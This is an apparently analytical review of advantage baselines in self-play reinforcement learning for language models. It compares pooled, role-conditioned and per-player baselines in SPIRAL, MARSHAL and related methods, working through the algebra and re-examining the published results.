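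The pooled mean is still zero, so subtracting it doesn't change the rewards. With rewards of +1 and −1 and no draws, the pooled standard deviation is always 1, so dividing by it doesn't change them either. GRPO then reduces to REINFORCE without a baseline. Draws change only the scale. If half the matches are drawn, the standard deviation is 0.71, so each win or loss counts 1.41 times as much.

Now suppose the first mover wins 70% of matches between equal players. Its average reward is $0.7 - 0.3 = +0.4$, and the second mover's is −0.4. A role-conditioned baseline subtracts these averages:

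| Result | Advantage with pooled mean | Advantage with role baseline |
|---|---|---|
| First mover wins | +1 | +0.6 |
| First mover loses | −1 | −1.4 |
| Second mover wins | +1 | +1.4 |
| Second mover loses | −1 | −0.6 |

The role baseline gives less credit for an expected win and more for an upset. It also makes the advantages smaller overall. Li and colleagues use the identity

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R-b)^2\big] = \mathrm{Var}(R) + \big(b - \mathbb{E}[R]\big)^2$$

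where $R$ is the reward in one role. The variance is $1 - 0.4^2 = 0.84$. A baseline of zero misses the role's mean by 0.4 and adds 0.16, which brings the second moment, the average squared advantage, to 1. The correct role baseline adds nothing and leaves 0.84. The saving is 4% if the first mover wins 60% of the time and 64% if it wins 90%, the same as the luck shares for two opponents with equally lopsided win rates.

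Smaller advantages do not guarantee a less noisy gradient, as Sakib's counterexample showed. Li and colleagues link the two by assuming that the squared size of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ is uncorrelated with the squared advantage. Gradient variance then increases linearly with the advantage's second moment. The assumption may fail if, for example, losses tend to come from long, unusual responses that also produce large gradients.

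### Pooling adds variance, not bias

*Breaking the Impasse* makes the stronger claim that a baseline shared between roles estimates both roles' expected rewards poorly, "leading to biased gradients". The estimates are poor, but that doesn't bias the gradients, because any constant baseline, including zero, leaves them unbiased.

Suppose the first mover has two openings and plays each half the time. Opening A wins 80% of matches and opening B wins 60%, for an overall win rate of 70%. With the pooled mean, A's average advantage is +0.6 and B's is +0.2. With the role baseline, they are +0.2 and −0.2. Averaged over many matches, the two baselines give the same update. The openings' probabilities must sum to one, so the update depends on the gap between their advantages, which is 0.4 in both cases. B therefore becomes less likely even with the pooled mean, where its advantage is positive.

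The two baselines can behave quite differently in any one batch. If the first mover wins all four matches in a group, which has a 24% chance, separate role means give every rollout an advantage of zero. The pooled mean gives all the first mover's responses +1 and all the second mover's −1, although neither role has both wins and losses to compare. The effects of these advantages cancel only over many groups.

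Another possible source of bias is that a player's baseline includes its opponent's reward from the same match, which depends on the player's own moves. In an exactly zero-sum game this is harmless, because the group's mean reward is always zero. A leave-one-out mean is also harmless. Four matches give eight rewards, so if one player's reward is $R$, the other seven must add up to $-R$. The baseline is then $-R/7$ and the advantage is $\tfrac{8}{7}R$, which only lengthens the step.

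Training rewards are not always exactly zero-sum. Li and colleagues, for example, give a reward of −1.5 to a response that exceeds the length limit. If a trainer pooled both sides' rewards with such a penalty included, the group mean would vary with the players' behaviour, which could introduce a small bias that shrinks as the group grows.

### When a role mean is worse than zero

Estimating a role's baseline with a leave-one-out mean over $n$ rollouts adds sampling error, which raises the second moment to $0.84\,(1 + \tfrac{1}{n-1})$ in the 70% game. This is 1.12 for four rollouts, 1.01 for six and 0.96 for eight. With fewer than seven rollouts per role, the pooled mean of zero would therefore be the better baseline, even though it ignores a large first-mover advantage. The more equal the roles are, the more rollouts a role baseline needs to break even.

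Li and colleagues measured this error directly. They froze two checkpoints of a model trained from Qwen3-4B-Base and had each play hundreds of new matches, five for each sampled game. The mean of the four other episodes in the same game and seat had an average squared error of 0.23 at one checkpoint and 0.24 at the other, more than the 0.16 that a baseline of zero would have in the 70% game. They reduced the error to under 0.10 by averaging the group mean with a prediction, fitted to earlier batches, based on the game's rules, size and seat.

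Such a blend is one way to get a usable role baseline from small groups. Liu and colleagues instead keep a running average for each role in SPIRAL, and MARSHAL uses a separate group for each player.

### Rewarding a strategy for being hard to exploit

Nie and colleagues took a different route and replaced the zero-sum reward. They score a proposed pair of strategies by its exploitability, which is how much the two players could gain in total if each switched to its best response to the other. For a row strategy $p$ and a column strategy $q$, this is

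$$\mathrm{Exploit}(A,p,q) = \max_i (Aq)_i - \min_j (p^{\top}A)_j$$

The first term is the most the row player could earn against $q$. The second is what the row player would earn with $p$ if the column player played its best response. At a Nash equilibrium, the two are equal, so exploitability is zero. The reward is 1 minus the ratio of exploitability to twice the range of payoffs, which keeps it between 0 and 1.

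In matching pennies, the row player wins 1 if two coins show the same face, and the column player wins 1 if they differ. If an output has both players choose heads, the row player has no reason to change, but the column player could gain 2 by switching to tails. The exploitability and the payoff range are both 2, so the reward is $1 - 2/4 = 0.5$. An output that has each player choose heads half the time earns 1. Role-merged scoring would have given the first output +1 and −1 and the second two zeros, so neither would have produced a net update. The exploitability reward avoids this cancellation because a mistake by either player lowers the same score.

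This also removes the co-player from the problem. All outputs for one table are scored by the same fixed test, like answers to a mathematics question. The method is single-agent training on a question about a game, which is why Nie and colleagues call it cooperative.

They trained Qwen3.5-9B on random 2×2 and 3×3 games and tested it on larger ones. The model gave four answers for each of 50 test games and succeeded on a game if its best answer had a normalised exploitability below 0.10, meaning that the two players' gains from deviating summed to less than a fifth of the payoff range. They used equilibria computed by a solver to train the supervised version but not the reward-trained version.

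| Results on 5×5 games | Best of four answers | First answer only |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 2% | 0% |
| Exploitability reward, average of three seeds | 37% | 21% |
| Supervised labels, average of three seeds | 61% | 33% |

The three runs with the exploitability reward scored 58%, 40% and 14%, so the average hides wide variation. A simple rule that picks the single row and column with the best worst-case payoffs succeeded in 28% of the same games. The weakest run scored below that even with four attempts, and the average for first answers was also lower, at 21%. The model evidently learned something from the reward, but less reliably than from the solver's answers.

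One argument for the reward is that it changes smoothly with the payoffs. If no payoff changes by more than $\delta$, the exploitability of a given pair changes by at most $2\delta$, whereas the equilibrium a solver chooses can change abruptly. Nie and colleagues thought this might help the model handle a different distribution of payoffs. One run looked promising, but the result did not hold when they repeated the test with 100 games and several seeds. On 8×8 games with normally distributed payoffs, the reward-trained models averaged 36% and the supervised models averaged 49%. Some failures were answers the grader could not parse, so the scores partly measure formatting.

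The theorem motivates this reward, but the experiments don't test the theorem. Nie and colleagues list the need for an exploitability objective among their experimental questions, but they report no role-merged training run. Such a run would mostly confirm the algebra. A more useful experiment would compare the exploitability reward with ordinary self-play, where one output supplies the row strategy and another the column strategy. The theorem doesn't rule that method out, so it doesn't show that zero-sum self-play in general needs replacing.

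Exploitability is also hard to use outside small games. Calculating it requires the whole payoff table and a complete strategy for each player, while a match of poker or a negotiation shows only the moves the players made. *NashPG* (2025) computes exploitability exactly for two small poker games, but in larger environments it trains a new opponent for 10,000 updates to look for weaknesses in a fixed policy. This gives a lower bound on exploitability, since a better opponent might find more weaknesses. Training a new opponent may be practical for an occasional evaluation, but not for every rollout in a group.

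A solver can sometimes provide a training signal with less compute. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) rewards individual poker actions using regrets from a solver, which measure how much better or worse an action does than the solver's current mixture of actions. The reward subtracts the average regret over all available actions, much as a group baseline subtracts the average over sampled ones. This works only if the game has already been solved, at least approximately.

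Outside zero-sum games, low exploitability may not be what a designer wants. *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies* (2026) gives the example of a cartel, which can be a Nash equilibrium because no member gains by leaving on its own, even though customers pay higher prices.

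## SPIRAL and a running baseline for each role

SPIRAL, the self-play system of Liu and colleagues, estimates each role's expected reward with a moving average of results from earlier matches and uses this as the role's baseline. It can therefore play each match once instead of repeating it to form a group.

One policy plays both players in three text games, which are noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker, and Simple Negotiation, where two players trade resources that they value differently. The winner gets +1 and the loser −1, and both get 0 for a draw. There is no reward before the end and no discounting, so all of a player's turns in a match share one advantage. Liu and colleagues trained every parameter of Qwen3-4B-Base, a four-billion-parameter model without instruction training, for 400 steps of 128 samples. This took about 25 hours on eight H100 processors. They call the 51,200 samples "game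 transitions", so each sample appears to be one turn rather than one match. Matches averaged about nine turns later in training, so each step would then contain about 14 matches, or four or five of each game.

### The algorithm

Role-conditioned advantage estimation (RAE) keeps a baseline $b_{G,p}$ for each game $G$ and role $p$. Three games with two roles each need six baselines, and all six start at zero. After each match, the trainer updates the baselines of the two roles in that game and then subtracts them from the rewards:

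$$b_{G,p} \leftarrow \alpha\, b_{G,p} + (1-\alpha)\,R_p$$
$$A_{G,p} = R_p - b_{G,p}$$

The decay rate $\alpha$ is 0.95, so each new result has a weight of 5%. The team's later code release, spiral-rl's *SPIRAL-on-Tinker*, enables the role baseline by default with the same decay rate.

The order of the two lines looks like a mistake. The trainer subtracts a baseline that already includes the match's own reward, and a baseline is not supposed to depend on the agent's own actions. Writing $b_{\text{old}}$ for the baseline before the update shows why it does no harm:

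$$A = R - \alpha\, b_{\text{old}} - (1-\alpha)R = \alpha\,(R - b_{\text{old}})$$

Suppose the first player's baseline is 0.40 and it loses. The updated baseline is $0.95 \times 0.40 - 0.05 = 0.33$, and the advantage is $-1 - 0.33 = -1.33$. This is 0.95 times −1.40, the advantage with the old baseline. Every advantage shrinks by the same 5%, just as every mean-only advantage does in a group of 20. SPIRAL uses the Adam optimiser, which divides each parameter's update by the recent size of its gradient and so largely cancels a constant factor.

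In a zero-sum game, the two roles' baselines are always negatives of each other, because both start at zero and every update changes them by opposite amounts. If the first player's baseline is 0.33, the second player's is −0.33. RAE therefore learns one number per game, which is how much the game favours the first player. If the game favours neither player, that number is close to zero and RAE is almost the same as using no baseline.

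### How far the baseline lags

A moving average trails behind a quantity that keeps changing. Suppose a role's expected reward rises by $d$ per match and the updated baseline has settled into trailing it by a constant lag $L$. Before the next update, the expected reward has risen again, so the gap is $L + d$. The update leaves a fraction $\alpha$ of that gap, and since the lag is constant, what is left must equal $L$:

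$$L = \alpha(L + d) \quad\Rightarrow\quad L = \frac{\alpha\, d}{1-\alpha}$$

With a decay of 0.95, the lag is $19d$. The old baseline lags by $20d$, and multiplying this by the factor of 0.95 in the advantage also gives $19d$, so the two ways of writing the advantage agree.

The lag makes the gradient estimate noisier, because the squared lag adds to the average squared advantage. It doesn't bias the estimate, though, since $b_{\text{old}}$ is fixed before the match begins.

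In SPIRAL, the baseline's lag adds very little to the average squared advantage. Over 400 steps, the first player's win rate in self-play rose from 42.7% to 62.4%. Ignoring draws, its expected reward rose from −0.15 to +0.25, or about 0.001 per step. Each step has about five matches per game, so the change per match, $d$, is roughly 0.0002 and the lag is 0.004. The squared lag is less than 0.00002, while the variance of the reward is close to 1. In a game that the first player wins 70% of the time, a baseline of zero adds 0.16 to the average squared advantage. For the lag to add as much, $d$ would have to be 0.02, which would take a player from losing every match to winning every match in 100 matches.

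The error from a sudden jump also fades quickly, with half of it gone after about 14 matches, or three steps. With the same decay, a running average that the trainer updates only once per batch would need 14 steps.

Random noise in the baseline matters more than the lag. If results are independent, a moving average has $(1-\alpha)/(1+\alpha)$ times the variance of a single result, which is 2.6% at a decay of 0.95, the same as for a plain average of 39 matches. In the 70% game, the average squared advantage is then 0.86, compared with 0.84 for a perfect role baseline, 0.96 for groups of eight and 1 for no baseline. A slower decay of 0.99 would lower the average squared advantage by only about another 2%.

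### Gains on reasoning benchmarks

Training on all three games raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on eight reasoning benchmarks, six of them in mathematics, from 34.0% to 44.5%, although the games contained no mathematics problems. Liu and colleagues repeated the main experiment with three random seeds and got 44.5 ± 0.5. A model fine-tuned on recorded matches played by the larger Qwen3-32B scored 39.6 ± 0.4, and doubling the number of matches did not help. Training on Kuhn poker alone raised the average to 43.4%.

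The SPIRAL paper attributes the transfer from games to mathematics to habits of reasoning that are useful in both. With GPT-4.1 as the classifier, the share of game traces containing explicit expected-value calculations rose from 15% to 78%, and the share of mathematics solutions containing them rose from 12% to 28%. This fits the explanation but doesn't establish that these habits caused the higher scores. The game traces also came mainly from matches the model won.

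Models with more prior training gained much less. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 23.9% to 25.9%, and a seven-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 rose from 60.4% to 61.8%. Base models often have trouble finishing an answer in the required form, so some of the ten-point gain may come from learning to do that. Direct reinforcement learning on mathematics problems did slightly better than the games, at 46.0%. SPIRAL still helped when added afterwards, raising the score to 47.9%.

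These comparisons show that self-play training helped, but they all used the same baseline. Only a separate ablation tests whether the role baseline matters.

### Reasoning traces that shrink to nothing

In the ablation, Liu and colleagues removed the role baselines and trained with plain REINFORCE. After 200 steps, the model's reasoning traces had shrunk from about 3,500 characters to almost none, and it was writing an empty reasoning block followed by a move such as "bet". Its mathematics score fell from 35% to 12% at about step 150, and its general reasoning score fell from 44% to 40%. Gradient norms started high, with spikes, and then dropped to near zero, while in the run with RAE they stayed around 0.1.

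A drop in reasoning length early in training is not enough to diagnose a collapse. In the successful multi-game run, average reasoning per turn fell from 4,061 tokens to 1,609 by step 128 and then recovered to 2,032. Over the same period, matches grew from 1.7 moves to 9.6, probably because the untrained model often lost immediately by making an invalid move.

The ablation compares a running average for each role with no baseline. It is also evidence against pooling both seats in one group, because subtracting the pooled mean, as in the case that Nie and colleagues analyse, is the same as subtracting nothing. It does not test a separate group mean for each role, which might also have prevented the collapse.

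Liu and colleagues explain the collapse by noisy gradients: the model swings between extreme strategies and settles on short responses. The size of the role gap makes this explanation hard to accept as it stands. Without draws, every squared reward is 1, so a perfect role baseline reduces the average squared advantage by the square of the role's expected reward. The win rates from the multi-game run give the following reductions:

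| Training step | First player's win rate | Its expected reward | Reduction in average squared advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.7% | −0.15 | 2.1% |
| 128 | 48.7% | −0.03 | 0.1% |
| 256 | 53.2% | +0.06 | 0.4% |
| 384 | 59.1% | +0.18 | 3.3% |
| 400 | 62.4% | +0.25 | 6.2% |

These figures are lower bounds if the win rates average over the three games, because a first-player advantage in one game can offset a second-player advantage in another. The ablation run may also have been more lopsided. Still, the role baseline removes very little variance in a roughly balanced game, and it is surprising that such a small change would determine whether a model keeps reasoning. The result could also reflect chance differences between runs, since the three-seed repetition covered SPIRAL and the fine-tuned model but not the ablation.

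Any baseline is also limited here, because the reward depends only on who wins. If a model can play well enough without reasoning, it can settle into a degenerate equilibrium where it earns the reward without the reasoning its designers wanted. RAE and plain REINFORCE have the same expected gradient, apart from the factor of 0.95, so RAE does not make reasoning any more rewarding. It may make the model less likely to drift into empty traces by accident, but ruling that out requires changing the reward or adding a constraint.

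### What self-play win rates can show

Liu and colleagues also compared self-play with training against fixed opponents. They trained separate models on Kuhn poker for 400 steps with identical settings, changing only the opponent. The table averages their benchmark results separately for mathematics and for the two general benchmarks, GPQA and MMLU-Pro:

| Training opponent | Six mathematics benchmarks | Two general benchmarks | All eight |
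|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 32.4% | 38.9% | 34.0% |
| Mistral-Small-3 | 26.3% | 39.6% | 29.6% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite | 29.4% | 45.4% | 33.4% |
| Copies of the model itself | 42.0% | 47.4% | 43.4% |

Self-play had the best results, but its advantage over training against Gemini was almost entirely in mathematics. Training against Gemini brought most of the same improvement on the general benchmarks. Elsewhere, Liu and colleagues put the gap at five points in mathematics and three in general reasoning, so its size is uncertain. Yuan and colleagues also found an advantage for self-play in MARSHAL, where training against a fixed opponent led to overfitting and worse results on other games.

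A fourth opponent made random but legal moves, and training against it failed completely. Language-model opponents sometimes make invalid moves, which gives the learner some easy wins early in training. The random player never does, so the learner has to write a valid, correctly formatted move on every turn to have any chance of winning. A model that writes valid moves half the time will make four in a row in only 6% of matches. When it loses every match, its baseline settles at −1 and its advantages at zero, so it gets no training signal, just as when all the rewards in a group are identical.

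The win rates during training come from two different tests:

| Training step | Model trained against Gemini, playing Gemini | Self-play model, playing its copy from 16 steps earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.0% | 52.3% |
| 128 | 37.5% | 51.7% |
| 384 | 62.5% | 50.9% |

The model that trained against Gemini raised its win rate from 0% to 62.5%. This is real progress against one opponent, though Liu and colleagues attribute it partly to the model learning to exploit Gemini's fixed habits. The self-play model's win rate is nearly flat because its opponent improves along with it. Liu and colleagues take this as confirmation that the opponent keeps pace, but a model that had stopped learning would also win about half its matches against a recent copy of itself.

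The training reward in self-play is even less informative, because it averages zero whether both players are beginners or experts. A change in the first player's win rate is also ambiguous, because it may come from better play in one seat or worse play in the other.

Playing an older copy adds a little information. The win rate averaged 51.6% across the three tests, which means odds of 1.066 to 1. If those odds multiplied over all 24 intervals of 16 steps, the final model would beat the starting model about 82% of the time. But a model that cycled through strategies, like a player who switches from rock to paper to scissors, could also win slightly more than half its games against every recent copy without ever improving on its starting point.

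Progress therefore has to be measured against an opponent that does not train. Liu and colleagues report that the multi-game self-play model's win rate against Gemini-2.0-Flash rose from 12.5% to 67.4%. The individual win rates for Kuhn poker and the negotiation game are all multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each came from only 16 matches. If so, the standard error is about 12 percentage points for win rates near 50%. In another of their evaluations, the multi-game model scored 54.3%, 53.9% and 33.2% on the three training games, an average of 47.1%, compared with 18.2% for the untrained model. The model clearly improved, but the 67.4% figure may overstate by how much.

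### Later tests of the role baseline

A running average works well in SPIRAL because there are only six baselines and the model plays each game many times. Li and colleagues had difficulty scaling up to 336 variants of 29 game families. RAE keeps a separate running mean for each variant and seat, and a training run visits most variants only a few times. After five visits, 77% of the weight is still on the initial value of zero. If a seat's expected reward is 0.4, its baseline averages only about 0.09 at that point.

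Dividing each running mean by the total weight of the results seen so far would remove this pull towards zero, but five results are still too few for a reliable average. Li and colleagues instead use their blend of group mean and fitted prediction, and they count variants as the same game if they differ only in how the game is written, such as in the marks used on a board. In their tests, self-play with this baseline outperformed self-play with RAE. Their result isn't evidence against using a running average for three games, but it is a reason not to expect one to work as well for hundreds.

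*Breaking the Impasse* (2026) comes closer to the comparison that the original ablation lacks. It tests SPIRAL alongside an adaptation of GRPO to self-play on three open-ended conversation games. In Don't Say It, each player tries to trick the other into saying a secret word. In Negotiation the players trade resources, and in Two Dollar they split a sum of money under hidden constraints. The table gives average results against GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5 and Gemini-2.0 for models trained from Qwen3-4B-Base:

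| Method | Don't Say It | Negotiation | Two Dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3.4 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| GRPO | 42.0 | 19.2 | 27.9 |
| SPIRAL | 45.9 | 16.8 | 27.7 |
| DEPT | 56.7 | 32.4 | 34.1 |

SPIRAL did better in one game, GRPO did better in another, and they were nearly equal in the third. On this evidence, a running average for each role has no general advantage over group baselines. The GRPO-trained model also played far better than the untrained one, so training can work without SPIRAL's baseline.

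Both methods did worse than DEPT (Dual-scale Evolutionary Policy Training), which *Breaking the Impasse* introduces for a different problem. During self-play on Negotiation, training reward and match length rose while the win rate against a fixed Gemini-2.0 fell, and nearly all matches began to end the same way. If one seat always wins, its baseline approaches 1, the other's approaches −1, and both advantages approach zero. Removing the baselines would make the advantages large again, but they wouldn't provide a useful signal, because identical rewards give no reason to prefer one response to another.

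DEPT keeps a fast and a slow running average for each role. When the two averages are close and match outcomes vary little, it treats training as stuck and shifts the baseline. It moves the baseline towards the highest value the fast average has reached for matches with the most common outcome, and towards the lowest for all other matches.

Suppose the fast average for the seat that usually loses has ranged from −0.9 to 0.2 and is now at −0.9. At full strength, DEPT gives a loss an advantage of $-1 - 0.2 = -1.2$ and a rare win an advantage of $1 + 0.9 = 1.9$. The difference is 3.1, compared with 2 under any ordinary baseline. For the other seat, the average has ranged from −0.2 to 0.9, and the difference between winning and losing falls to 0.9. DEPT therefore widens the gap between the advantages of a win and a loss for the seat that is losing and narrows it for the seat that is winning.

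DEPT's baseline depends on the outcome, and therefore on the player's own actions, so it changes the expected gradient and is no longer a variance-reduction method. This bias is deliberate and may be useful, but it has an effect only if at least a few matches end differently from the rest. If every match ends the same way, all of a seat's responses get the same advantage, and the expected update is zero whether that advantage is −0.1 or −1.2.

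## MARSHAL and separate groups for each player

SPIRAL tracks each role's expected reward with a running average. MARSHAL instead calculates a new average for each player from every batch, which is closer to GRPO. *MARS* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the MARSHAL paper, also changed which rewards each turn gets credit for. Most of the reported gains come from both changes together.

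### From one group to one group per player

In the naive extension of GRPO that they start from, all players' trajectories form one group. A trajectory is the sequence of one player's turns and rewards in a match, and every turn $k$ of trajectory $i$ gets the same advantage, based on the trajectory's total reward $R^i$:

$$A_k^i = \frac{R^i - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

A good turn in a lost match therefore gets as much blame as the blunder that lost it.

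MARSHAL's first change is to credit a turn only with rewards from that turn onwards. Its second is to compare a player's turns only with turns by the same player $p$:

$$R_k^{p,i} = \sum_{j=k}^{K} r_j^{p,i} \qquad\qquad A_k^{p,i} = R_k^{p,i} - \mathrm{mean}(R^p)$$

Here $r_j$ is the reward for turn $j$, $K$ is the player's last turn, and $R^p$ contains the returns from every turn of every trajectory by player $p$. Yuan and colleagues call the second change "agent-specific advantage normalization", but the formula only subtracts a mean. The missing division by the standard deviation is a third difference from the naive version.

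Suppose a game has two rounds in which points change hands, with one turn per player in each round. In match A, the first player wins 1 point and then 3. In match B, it wins 3 and then loses 1. The table shows each change separately and both together. It leaves out the naive version's division by the standard deviation, which would only shrink the naive column by a factor of 3.16.

| Player and match | Rewards by turn | One group, total reward | Player groups only | Later rewards only | Both changes |
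|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First player, A | +1, +3 | +4, +4 | +1, +1 | +4, +3 | +2, +1 |
| First player, B | +3, −1 | +2, +2 | −1, −1 | +2, −1 | 0, −3 |
| Second player, A | −1, −3 | −4, −4 | −1, −1 | −4, −3 | −2, −1 |
| Second player, B | −3, +1 | −2, −2 | +1, +1 | −2, +1 | 0, +3 |

In match B, the first player's second turn lost a point. The naive scheme still makes that turn more likely, because the player finished ahead. Using player groups alone correctly penalises that turn, but also penalises the opening turn, which won 3 points. With both changes, the opening turn gets an advantage of zero and the second turn gets −3.

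The order of summing and centring matters too. *DeepSeekMath*'s variant for step-by-step rewards normalises each reward first and then adds up the results. Yuan and colleagues object that these sums no longer average to zero. A more serious problem arises when matches vary in length. If $m$ is the average reward per turn, centring first gives

$$\sum_{j=k}^{K}(r_j - m) = R_k - m\,(K-k+1)$$

which charges the player $m$ for every turn from $k$ to the end. The player's moves affect how many turns that is, so the charge changes what it learns. When $m$ is positive, training favours ending the match early. Summing first avoids this, because the trainer subtracts the same number however long the match lasts.

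### What a single mean has to cover

Computing a new mean for each batch avoids lag but uses no earlier matches, so the mean's accuracy depends on the size of the batch. MARSHAL's batches are large enough, with 128 trajectories per game, or 64 per player if every match contributes two. SPIRAL's moving average effectively covers 39 matches. In a game that the first player wins 70% of the time, the average squared advantage would be about 0.85 with MARSHAL's mean and 0.86 with SPIRAL's, so the choice between them hardly matters.

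Much of the remaining variance comes from factors the player's role does not determine. Under optimal play, the first player in Kuhn poker loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand, so a perfect role baseline lowers the average squared advantage by only about 0.003. The cards matter far more: if both players always passed, the higher card would win one chip, so a king would always win, a jack would always lose and a queen would break even on average. The player's own card would then explain two-thirds of the variance. MARSHAL's groups, as Yuan and colleagues describe them, mix different deals, board positions and opponent replies.

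The mean also combines early and late turns. In the example, the first player's return averages 3 from its first turn and 1 from its second, but both turns get a baseline of 2, so the advantage is one point too high on first turns and one point too low on second turns. The same happens in any game where players collect points as they go, because there is more left to win at the start.

MT-GRPO, another method, compares each turn's reward with the average reward at the same turn in other matches. Yuan and colleagues note that few matches reach the later turns, so the averages for those turns are noisy. They trained one model with each method on noughts and crosses, and MARSHAL scored higher in five of six test games. But MT-GRPO averages only the immediate reward. They did not test averaging later rewards for each turn number, which might work better than either method.

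These mismatches would only add noise if every response had the same weight in the update. MARSHAL's training objective, like GRPO's, divides each response's contribution by its length $|y|$, and this makes the baseline matter on average too. For a constant $b$,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{b}{|y|}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\right] = b\,\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\right]$$

which is generally not zero, because the policy affects how long its responses are. If a pooled baseline makes one role's advantages 0.4 too high, training also pushes that role towards shorter responses, and it pushes the disadvantaged role towards longer ones. Pooling roles is therefore unbiased only without this division, as in Dr. GRPO. A correct role mean removes the push that comes from the gap between roles, but not the similar push from the gap between early and late turns.

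### Gains in games and on benchmarks

Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, an instruction-tuned model, for 200 steps. They trained three specialists on one game each and a generalist on all three. The games were noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker, and Mini Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own and give hints about what to play. Both players get a point for each card played correctly, up to four.

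MARSHAL then tested the models on these games and on a harder, related game for each: Connect Four, Leduc Hold'em (a larger poker game) and Simple Hanabi. In the competitive games, the opponents were search programs or policies at or close to a Nash equilibrium. In Hanabi, the model played with a copy of itself. Each evaluation covered 1,000 games.

The paper's headline result is an improvement of up to 28.7% on held-out games, achieved in Leduc Hold'em. The figure is a difference in points on a scale from the worst observed result to the theoretical best. The raw returns indicate that it is the generalist's lead over SPIRAL, while its lead over the untrained Qwen3-4B is about 16 points. Yuan and colleagues give a maximum of 28.1% in their ICLR 2026 slides. The generalist lost an average of 0.49 chips per hand to the near-equilibrium opponent, compared with 0.66 for the untrained model. The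 gain in Simple Hanabi was clearer, from 0.83 to 2.21 cards out of six.

They also tested the models on seven mathematics and general-knowledge benchmarks. Each model answered alone, then as part of MAD, where agents debate opposing sides, and AutoGen, where they work together:

| Average over seven benchmarks | Untrained | SPIRAL | MARSHAL generalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 60.74 | 63.75 | 62.79 |
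| In MAD | 72.45 | 73.41 | 75.96 |
| In AutoGen | 79.14 | 80.05 | 82.15 |

SPIRAL scored about a point higher when the models worked alone, while MARSHAL was ahead by about two points or more in both multi-agent systems. The largest gain on AIME, a mathematics competition, was in AutoGen, where the score rose from 56.67% to 66.67%, or from 17 to 20 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024. Working alone, the generalist solved one fewer problem than the untrained model.

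The SPIRAL comparison mixes differences in method with differences in training games. To separate them, Yuan and colleagues trained another model on MARSHAL's games with SPIRAL's advantages, which are the same for all of a player's turns in a match. The table uses the paper's 0–100 scale, with the untrained model's raw returns converted to match:

| Game | Untrained | SPIRAL's advantages | MARSHAL |
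|---|---|---|---|
| Noughts and crosses | 44.4 | 48.4 | 53.1 |
| Kuhn poker | 33.1 | 42.1 | 40.1 |
| Mini Hanabi | 30.0 | 24.9 | 54.3 |
| Connect Four | 15.7 | 9.7 | 20.0 |
| Leduc Hold'em | 38.2 | 6.1 | 54.6 |
| Simple Hanabi | 13.9 | 5.5 | 36.8 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that SPIRAL's estimator struggles to assign credit in cooperative games, where rewards arrive throughout the match. That would explain a failure to improve at Hanabi, but not why the model ended up below its starting point in four of the six games, or why the largest fall was in Leduc Hold'em, where chips change hands only at the end. With a single run, it is hard to tell whether the estimator is weak or the training run went wrong. The result is also weak evidence about moving averages, which are about as precise as MARSHAL's means at this batch size.

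### Removing the player groups

The ablation removes the separate player groups from each specialist's training, so both players share one mean. Yuan and colleagues report that performance drops, especially for specialists trained on competitive games. The table gives each specialist's average return per game on its own game and on a harder related one. For competitive games, the returns are averaged over both seats. The noughts-and-crosses and Connect Four figures come from play against the weaker of two search opponents.

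| Specialist's training game | Test game | Untrained | With player groups | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noughts and crosses | Noughts and crosses | −0.113 | 0.074 | 0.139 |
| Noughts and crosses | Connect Four | −0.687 | −0.545 | −0.641 |
| Kuhn poker | Kuhn poker | −0.145 | −0.105 | −0.113 |
| Kuhn poker | Leduc Hold'em | −0.660 | −0.394 | −0.761 |
| Mini Hanabi | Mini Hanabi | 1.200 | 2.222 | 2.100 |
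| Mini Hanabi | Simple Hanabi | 0.833 | 2.036 | 1.925 |

Removing the groups did not hurt the competitive specialists in their own games. The noughts-and-crosses specialist did better, mainly because its average as first player rose from 0.506 to 0.654, a rise of about four standard errors. It also did better against the stronger search opponent. The difference in Kuhn poker is far too small to distinguish from noise, since each seat's average has a standard error of at least 0.03 chips.

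The losses appear in games the specialists had not trained on. The largest loss in the table is the Kuhn specialist's in Leduc Hold'em, where a player can lose up to 13 chips in a hand and averages are less precise. But in the same game, the noughts-and-crosses specialist improved from −0.610 to −0.527 without the groups. The results are more consistent in Simple Hanabi, where removing the groups lowered the noughts-and-crosses specialist's score from 1.785 to 1.303 and the Kuhn specialist's from 1.761 to 1.345.

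The Hanabi specialist gives a rough idea of how much two runs can differ by chance. Both players get the same points in Hanabi, so separate means are almost the same as one shared mean, and removing the groups should change very little. Its scores still fell by about 0.12 in Mini Hanabi and 0.11 in Simple Hanabi. The drops of more than 0.4 for the competitive specialists are much larger, although the paper reports no repeated runs or error bars.

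Some of these drops may reflect longer responses rather than worse play. In a separate experiment, Yuan and colleagues removed a reward for short responses when training the noughts-and-crosses specialist. Its average response grew from 1,700 to 1,954 tokens, and the share of Simple Hanabi games it lost by exceeding the length limit rose from 14.3% to 27.3%. Its score fell to about 1.2 cards, close to the 1.303 scored by the specialist trained without player groups. Pooling the players can also affect response length, because the objective divides by length, but Yuan and colleagues do not report response lengths for that ablation.

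The benchmark results are mixed. When the specialists answered questions alone, removing the player groups raised the seven-benchmark average for all three by 0.4 to 2.4 points. For the multi-agent systems, the ablation results for MAD and AutoGen appear to be swapped in the appendix, since each set fits the other system's usual range. If so, removing the groups lowered all six averages by 0.1 to 2.6 points.

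None of these models collapsed the way SPIRAL's did without its role baseline, even though a pooled mean in a zero-sum game is almost the same as no baseline. SPIRAL started from a base model, whereas MARSHAL started from an instruction-tuned one and added a KL penalty to keep it close to its original behaviour. Either difference could have prevented a collapse. Role baselines are therefore not always necessary to keep a model reasoning during self-play.

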